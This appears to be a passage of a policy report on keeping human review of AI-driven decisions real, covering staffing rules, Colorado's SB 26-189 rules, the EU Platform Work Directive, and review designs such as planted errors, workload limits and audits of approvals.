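Railroads and unions had the same argument about firemen, who tended the boilers of steam locomotives. Firemen stayed on many diesel locomotives, which have no boiler fire. Their union said that they served as lookouts and helped the engineer. In 1963, an arbitration board let the railroads eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. The lookout argument was plausible, and unions now make a similar one for conductors. A record of what firemen had noticed would have been a better basis for settling the firemen's dispute than their job title.

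Keeping a post that adds little safety can do harm as well as waste money. Suppose a new machine would save a firm $15 an hour in labor and prevent $10 an hour of injuries to other people. If a rule also requires a $22-an-hour attendant who prevents only another $1 of harm an hour, the firm won't buy the machine, and the injuries will continue. This is the best argument against permanent staffing rules, including the proposed requirement for monitors in Minneapolis robotaxis. The argument is weaker when the machine is new and nobody knows how much harm it will do.

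### One worker per crane

A union contract can have the same effect as a staffing law. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, then agreed to a contract with port employers that runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated equipment but lets ports add semi-automated cranes under certain conditions. According to press reports at the time, employers promised at least one union worker for each additional crane, even though one person can often supervise several.

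If one operator could safely supervise four stacking cranes by remote control, employing three more would add $189 an hour at the top base wage of $63 that the contract eventually reaches. If the cranes move 80 containers in that hour, the added cost is about $2.36 per container, a small fraction of the cost of shipping one. The ban on full automation could cost more, but the amount is uncertain. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in 2018 that automated ports had lower operating costs than conventional ones but were less productive.

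The operators watch for a defined failure, such as a crane about to hit a truck, and can stop it. It is less clear whether four operators would catch more failures than one would. A single operator may be busy with one crane when another needs help, as with the remotely monitored store robots, while an operator with one reliable crane may stop paying attention. Ports could compare near misses at different staffing levels, but neither side has much reason to do so when the number of workers per crane is guaranteed.

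### What a protected worker can add

The best case for these rules starts with what workers learn on the job, which managers may not know and the machine's developer almost certainly doesn't. For example, a grocery attendant learns which alarms are usually false, and a conductor learns where a train tends to block a crossing.

Workers who notice a danger also need to be able to act on it. Stopping a crane or holding a train costs the employer money, so a worker who can be fired for it may keep quiet. Alison Morantz found in 2013 that unionized American coal mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths than comparable mines without a union. Unionized mines reported more minor injuries, perhaps because their workers felt safer reporting them. Coal mining is very different from AI oversight, and the union and non-union mines may have differed in other ways. Still,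 the results fit the idea that protected workers are more willing to speak up about danger.

Junior crew jobs also train people for senior ones. Most American train engineers started as conductors, and airline captains spend years as first officers. A railroad or airline that cut the junior job would have to pay for other training, such as simulators, so it would save less than the junior employee's wage.

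The EU's Platform Work Directive protects workers who override automated decisions instead of setting a fixed number of staff. It covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, and EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. Platforms must have enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the training and authority to override a decision. A platform can't dismiss or discipline these people for doing that job. At least every two years, it must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions, with workers' representatives involved. These evaluations should create some of the record that staffing ratios lack.

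The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. This goes further than California's SB 947, which only requires a person to corroborate the software's recommendation. As with the product liability directive, a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't rely on this one directly against a private platform.

Much will depend on how many reviewers count as enough. A platform that closes 2,000 accounts a week would need about 12 full-time employees to spend 15 minutes on each. At 15 seconds each, one person could review them all in little more than a working day. That reviewer would be protected, trained and authorized to override the software, but wouldn't have time to find reasons to do so.

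## Which policy designs keep the review real?

Review is most likely to stay real if somebody regularly measures whether reviewers catch errors and the firm loses something when they don't. Under most laws, it matters only whether a person took part and had the power to disagree. Under rules Colorado adopted in November 2026, a firm may also have to prove that the person had enough time, expertise and independent information. Airport security and cancer screening have used stricter designs for decades, and their experience suggests which ones might work for AI.

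### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about jobs, homes, loans, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when an AI output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Someone who gets an unfavorable decision can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the AI's output, but the definition doesn't mention how much time the review should get.

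The attorney general's rules make it difficult for an employer to stay outside the law by saying that its recruiter barely looked at the AI's score. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the state presumes an AI score, ranking or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analyzed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It also helps if the decision departed from the AI's output.

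In one example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The state still presumes that the scores mattered, but the manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's reading of the August draft, concluded that the presumption covers most tools for screening applicants and ranking résumés. CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from a technology trade group, asked the state for roughly the opposite presumption, that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision. Authority is the easiest of the conditions to satisfy on paper,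 because an employer can write it into every recruiter's job description.

California's new privacy rules, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, are closer to what industry asked for. They cover only AI that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision. An employer with such a person is exempt in California, but in Colorado the same employer is covered unless it produces evidence that it qualifies for an exemption.

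### An appeal may cost less than proof

An employer that fails to rebut the presumption pays no penalty but must explain the rejection within 30 days and offer a human review to anyone who asks. That may be cheaper than rebutting the presumption.

For the retailer whose recruiter clears 300 rejections before lunch, five minutes of independent analysis per applicant would take 25 hours and cost $750 at $30 an hour. If the retailer accepts that the law applies, software can write most of the explanations. If 5% of the applicants then ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would cost $150. Many employers will probably choose to handle appeals and leave the first decision as it is. Rejected applicants would still be better off than before, since they would get a reason and could ask for a review.

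The explanation given to rejected applicants could make nominal sign-off riskier. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the explanation to describe the role of any human reviewer and not to mislead. If a recruiter rejected 300 applicants in four hours, an average of 48 seconds each, a retailer that told them the recruiter had carefully considered them would be making a false statement in writing.

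According to Staney, the employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. The ban stops an employer from having a second AI write the review for a person to sign. It may also take away useful tools, such as software that searches a long file. The first AI's output can still anchor the reviewer, because the statute requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand it. Ogletree, a law firm, notes that the August draft called for the reviewer, "whenever feasible", to be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. This is sensible, because subordinates may be reluctant to overrule their boss.

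The appeal has other weak points. Somebody else may have the job after 45 days, and the statute requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with thousands of applicants for each opening could argue that a review isn't commercially reasonable.

### The law starts in January, but enforcement may not

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, though Staney wrote on December 3 that they weren't yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a firm has 60 days to fix a violation. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* let the attorney general skip this period for knowing or repeated violations and ended it in 2030.

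A cure period works well when a firm has failed to provide a notice, but badly when its human review is only nominal. The firm can approve rejections in seconds until it receives a notice of violation, then review the disputed cases properly within 60 days. It pays almost nothing for the first violation unless the attorney general can show that it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

A federal court order may delay enforcement further. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which SB 26-189 replaced. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state can't investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order is more generous than a postponement because the state can't punish those violations later. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the order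 a short-term reprieve for businesses.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) issued the order in April, before the new law passed. But the order gives xAI 28 days to file its request after the state adopts final rules under the 2024 law or any replacement, and Staney treats the pause as covering the new law. If November 19 counts as final adoption, the deadline is December 17.

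Businesses also object to the timetable. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that it wanted at least a year after the final rules and wasn't satisfied with the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber also objected that the state had published no figures on compliance costs. That complaint is fair, because keeping evidence of how a manager decided on every candidate takes time, and nobody has shown that this evidence improves decisions.

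### Testing reviewers before their review counts

Colorado's rules cover a reviewer's working conditions. Under a stricter rule, a firm would get legal credit for a reviewer only after showing that the reviewer catches errors. Ben Green, who examined 41 human oversight policies, proposes something similar for governments. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to present evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the plan.

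American laboratories already test one kind of reviewer. Everyone who examines Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer has to pass a yearly test, usually on ten slides, with a score of at least 90%. In 2005, the first year of national testing, about 9% of people failed on their first attempt. Among pathologists who screened slides without a technician's help, about a third failed. A license and a title evidently did not guarantee that these people could spot signs of cancer.

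Ten slides are too few, however. If every slide counted equally, a reader who was right 80% of the time would have a 38% chance of passing, and a reader who was right 95% of the time would have a 9% chance of failing. With 50 slides and the same pass mark, each mistake would happen about 5% of the time or less. The longer test takes five times as much paid time, which is affordable once a year but not every time the AI changes.

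The more serious weakness is that a test measures what reviewers can do rather than what they usually do. The background-report company's clerk could spend six minutes on each report during the test, pass, and return to ten-second glances the next morning.

### Enough time for each case

A limit on cases per reviewer stops a firm from assigning more than a person can review carefully. American law allows one person to examine at most 100 Pap smears in 24 hours, and European airport rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing before a break of at least ten minutes.

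A small 2015 experiment provides some direct evidence that faster review is less accurate. Five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal speed and then about twice as fast, and the share of scans with a major miss rose from 10% to about 27%. A sample of five can't establish how large the effect is in general, but few would doubt that rushing increases errors.

For the background-report company, a limit of 80 reports in an eight-hour day would allow six minutes for each. At $20 an hour, the clerk's time would cost $2.00 per report, up from 33 cents when the clerk has to clear 60 an hour. The limit would also have to change with the task, because six minutes may be right for a common name in one county but far too short for somebody who has lived in five states.

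Automation can also weaken a workload limit. When laboratories began using machines that pick out suspicious areas of a Pap smear, regulators let a slide count as half if the technician looked only at those areas, so a technician could in theory review 200 slides a day. In 2013, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology concluded that this was too many and recommended that laboratories average no more than 70. Employers that use AI will presumably argue, as the machines' makers did, that each case now takes less effort. Sometimes they will be right, so the limit should depend on measured catch rates.

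A firm can comply with a workload limit without improving its reviews. The clerk might spend one minute on the report and five on the phone. The firm could add other duties, or treat the maximum as a quota, which the Pap smear rules expressly forbid. Real review takes time, but compliance with the limit doesn't show how reviewers use that time.

### Planting errors

Airports test their baggage screeners on the job. Software adds a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener has to flag it. Once the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the object was fake. The airport learns how many fake objects each screener catches, and the screener gets practice spotting objects they rarely see.

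Practice matters because people miss more of what they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. So as an AI makes fewer mistakes, its reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep finding the rare ones.

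The background-report company could use this method cheaply. A clerk who checks 80 reports a day encounters about 25 real mistakes in three months, and nobody knows how many the clerk misses. If the company altered 2% of the reports, the clerk would also encounter about 100 planted mistakes, and the company could check which ones the clerk caught. That would be enough to measure a 70% catch rate to within about nine percentage points. It would cost around $200 in the clerk's time, plus the work of making realistic mistakes. The software would have to remove every planted mistake before a report went out, since a fake criminal record could lead a landlord to turn down a real person.

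Even 30 planted mistakes would usually be enough to show whether the clerk was reading the reports. A careful clerk would catch about 21 of them, and one who only glanced would probably catch one or none.

Still, regular planted errors don't guarantee good security. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past screeners at American airports in 67 of 70 attempts. The airports had used planted images for years. The undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the comparison isn't exact. But screeners may have been good at finding the threats in the image library and bad at finding what a person trying to fool them would bring.

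A firm that tests its human reviewers by planting mistakes in AI output could inflate their scores by choosing obvious mistakes, such as a criminal record for somebody born in 1890, or by warning staff when a test is coming. Reviewers may also learn what planted mistakes look like. A regulator or insurer could make these tests harder to game by supplying the mistakes itself and basing them on real ones that people reported later. It should also count false alarms, or a clerk could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

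Planting errors to test reviewers works only if somebody knows the right answer. It works well for wrong court records, missed tumors and broken code, but poorly for hiring, because nobody can look up whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. An employer could plant a clear factual mistake, such as two missing years of experience, but that would test only part of the recruiter's job.

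### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first tend to agree with it, so a rule could require them to record their own view beforehand. One of two standards in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would have let a firm rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before the AI output was available. Under the other, the firm would instead have had to show independent analysis of substantial information. The adopted rules seem to follow this second standard more closely.

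The evidence for this design is encouraging but mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide first. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did. Participants liked the most effective methods least, so a firm that chooses a design by staff preference may well pick a less effective one.

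Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, so they were more independent but not clearly more accurate. This is an improvement when the AI is weak, but could make decisions worse when the AI is more accurate than its reviewers.

Recording both judgments also shows when the AI changed a reviewer's mind. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI. Their estimates improved overall with the AI, but in 7% of cases they replaced a good estimate with the AI's bad one. A firm with such records could see whether its reviewers deferred to the AI too easily.

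Requiring reviewers to decide before they see the AI's report is expensive because they do much of the work the AI was meant to save. Suppose the clerk takes 15 minutes to search the court records without the report and catches 90% of mistakes. At $20 an hour, the search costs $5.00 and prevents $9.00 of harm per report, for a net benefit to society of $4.00. The ordinary six-minute check costs $2.00 and prevents $7.00 of harm, for a net benefit of $5.00. Deciding first would make more sense for a sample of reports, or for decisions where an error does far more damage.

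A hurried reviewer can easily defeat this rule by typing "reject" for every applicant before opening the file and clicking "confirm" when the score appears. The log will show an independent judgment for each applicant. Somebody who examined it could see that the reviewer entered each judgment within seconds, but only if the software recorded the times and somebody had a reason to look.

### Checking approvals as well as overrides

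Many firms and agencies examine a reviewer's decision only when the reviewer disagrees with the software. New Jersey law, for example, requires judges to explain a pretrial release order that departs from the risk assessment's recommendation, but not one that follows it. A reviewer who has to write an explanation only after disagreeing will find it easier to agree.

Auditing a random sample of approvals removes this advantage. Under the Pap smear rules, a supervisor or another qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the slides that a technician has called normal. American states also audit their decisions on unemployment benefits. Each year they investigate random samples of paid and denied claims, including about 150 of each of three kinds of denial. The samples don't depend on appeals, so they also cover people who never appealed.

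An audit is a poor way to catch individual mistakes. Of 1,000 background reports, five contain a mistake, and a careful clerk misses one or two of them. If a second clerk rechecks 100 of the reports at $2.00 each, the company spends $200 for roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding a missed mistake. That is about $1,900 for each mistake found, almost as much as the $2,000 of harm the mistake would do. An audit would also need thousands of rechecked reports to show that the first clerk had only been glancing at them, whereas planted mistakes can show this in a few days.

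Audits are better at finding mistakes that nobody thought to plant. For example, a second clerk might discover that the software has started to list sealed records. The second clerk has to work without seeing the AI's report or the first clerk's approval. A firm that wants clean results can undermine the audit by showing the second clerk both, or by having the same two people audit each other every month.

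Requiring reviewers to override the AI a certain percentage of the time would be a simpler rule, but it can force them to reject correct reports. If the clerk had to reject 5% of 1,000 reports, no more than five of those 50 rejections could involve a mistake, and at least 45 people would have their applications delayed for nothing. Colorado's rules don't set a quota, but they count a decision that departed from the AI's output as evidence that the output didn't control it. An employer might therefore want a few departures on file. It could get them by interviewing some low-scoring candidates it had no intention of hiring, which would waste their time and make its review look independent.

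### A defense for firms that can prove real review

The law could make a firm liable for its AI's errors but reduce or remove that liability if the firm proves that its review was real. The conditional rule in De Chiara and colleagues' model works roughly like this.

Such a defense is most useful when few injured people sue. At $20 an hour, the background-report company does better with no review, because it expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm. A defense that succeeds only if the company reviews carefully changes that decision.

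| What the company does | Clerk's pay | Liability | Total per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Careful review, no defense available | $2.00 | $0.75 | $2.75 |
| Careful review, half the liability excused | $2.00 | $0.38 | $2.38 |
| Careful review, all the liability excused | $2.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Glance, if courts accept it as real review | $0.06 | $0.00 | $0.06 |

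Excusing half the liability is enough to make careful review the cheapest honest option, and it still leaves some compensation for applicants harmed by mistakes the clerk missed. A complete defense would leave those applicants with nothing and encourage too much checking as the AI improved. A company otherwise liable for all the harm would keep paying for careful review to get the defense until the error rate fell below 0.10%, even though the review stops being worth its cost to society at about 0.14%.

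American employment law illustrates the danger in the last row of the table. In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some claims of sexual harassment if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct it. Complaint procedures and training became the standard evidence of that care. Dobbin and Kalev (2019) studied 805 companies over 32 years and used the number of women in management as a sign of whether such programs worked, since women who face harassment often quit. The number fell after companies introduced complaint procedures and rose after they trained managers to intervene, even though the two programs might look equally good in court.

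A defense for AI review should therefore depend on a result, such as the share of mistakes planted by an outsider that reviewers catch. Colorado's law doesn't offer such a defense. In the version introduced, complying with the act was no defense under any other law, and developers and deployers couldn't use contracts to pass on liability for their own part in unlawful discrimination. These rules preserve both parties' incentive to prevent discrimination, but they give an employer with excellent reviewers little credit for them when a rejected applicant sues.

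### When should a rule let the human go?

A rule that requires human oversight should also state what evidence would end the requirement. Otherwise firms will keep paying for review after it stops being useful, and will be tempted to make it as cheap as possible. California already lets companies remove drivers from self-driving vehicles in stages, and can require the drivers again.

Before the background-report company drops its check, it should have to show that the AI's error rate is below that 0.14%. Because its clerk catches only 70% of mistakes, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 careful checks in a row that find no mistakes. Those checks would cost $6,000, as much as three mistakes. The reports would have to be a random sample of the company's real work, because a company that chose its own cases could pick easy ones, such as applicants with unusual names and short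 histories.

After that, the clerk could check one report in 50, at an average of four cents per report. If a software update caused mistakes in 5% of reports, the clerk would find the first one after about 1,400 reports on average. By then, about 70 people would have a wrong report. Checking one in ten would cut this to about 14 people, for 20 cents per report. How much to check depends mainly on how many reports the company would send out before anyone else noticed the mistakes.

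Appeals should stay too. They can be the cheapest way to find mistakes, and they bring in cases from people whose circumstances no sample includes. But a fall in complaints shouldn't count as proof that the AI has improved, since the company may have hidden the complaint form.

An update can make this evidence out of date. Colorado's statute requires developers to notify deployers of material updates, meaning those likely to affect a system's performance or intended use. A staged rule could bring back full review after each notice until a new sample passed. But developers would then have a reason to call every update minor, and deployers to postpone updates that made the AI safer. A shorter test after each update, perhaps with planted mistakes based on earlier failures, seems a reasonable compromise.

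A firm could also satisfy a staged rule by sampling indefinitely without acting on the results. The rule should therefore set in advance how many mistakes trigger a return to human review. It should also require the firm to keep enough trained people to do that review, which means that removing reviewers saves less than it first appears.

### The case for people who add no accuracy

Everything so far treats review as a way to catch errors. Some people think this misses the point, and they have two good arguments.

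People who stop doing a job get worse at it, and society may need them to do it when the AI fails. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots kept their manual skills, but many struggled with mental tasks such as tracking the plane's position without a map display or working out which instrument had failed. Pilots are highly trained and regularly tested, so office workers who approve an AI's output all day would probably do worse.

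The need to preserve skill is a reason for practice more than for a human in every decision. Approving AI output may preserve very little skill. If the background-report company had its clerks compile 5% of the reports by hand, at $5.00 each, the cost would average 25 cents across all reports, compared with $2.00 per report for checking them all. The clerks would get better practice, and the company could compare their work with the AI's. Practice costs more in jobs that take years to learn, but the skill argument is also stronger in those jobs.

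The other argument is that citizens are entitled to have somebody answer for the use of public power, even if software would make the same decision slightly more accurately. German law lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. A computer may therefore calculate a tax bill, but a person has to weigh whether a family deserves an exception.

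*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) goes further, arguing that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work for them. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, leak it or carry it out slowly. Replacing them with AI one office at a time may look sensible at each step but could leave the public with much less influence. The prediction is theoretical, and elections, courts and a free press also limit power. But it identifies a gap in the case for measurement, since a record of caught errors doesn't include the orders that a government never gave because its staff would have refused.

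Both arguments require people who can review decisions properly. An official who approves 480 benefit cuts a day won't stop an unlawful one, and won't learn much about benefits either. Democratic control requires officials who understand the system and can halt it without risking their jobs. It may not need many of them, and they may not need to see every case. A legislature can reasonably pay for more people than accuracy justifies, as long as it says so openly and doesn't count them as a safeguard against errors they aren't catching.

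### The designs compared

The evidence ratings below refer to how well each design keeps human review of AI effective. Most of the evidence comes from other fields or from small experiments.

| Design | What it requires | What it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before review counts | Tests of reviewers, or evidence of time, expertise and independent analysis | Credit for a reviewer who can't catch errors | Moderate for tests of skill; none yet for Colorado's rules |
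| Limits on cases | A maximum workload that varies with the task | Quotas that make review impossible | Moderate that speed causes misses; weak for any particular limit |
| Planted errors | Realistic mistakes with known answers, preferably from an outsider | Undetected glancing, and loss of practice with rare errors | Strong as a measure of attention; moderate for better detection |
| Judgment before the AI's answer | A recorded view and the time it took | Anchoring on the AI | Moderate for independence; mixed for accuracy |
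| Audits of approvals | Blind rechecks of a random sample | Safety in always agreeing, and unknown kinds of error going unnoticed | Long use in laboratories and benefits offices; little on AI |
| Liability with a defense | Payment for harm unless the firm proves real review | Dropping useful review because few victims sue | Theory only, with a warning from harassment law |
| Staged removal | Measured performance, then sampling, appeals and a trigger for return | Paying for useless review, or removing useful review too early | Sound statistics; little experience outside vehicles |
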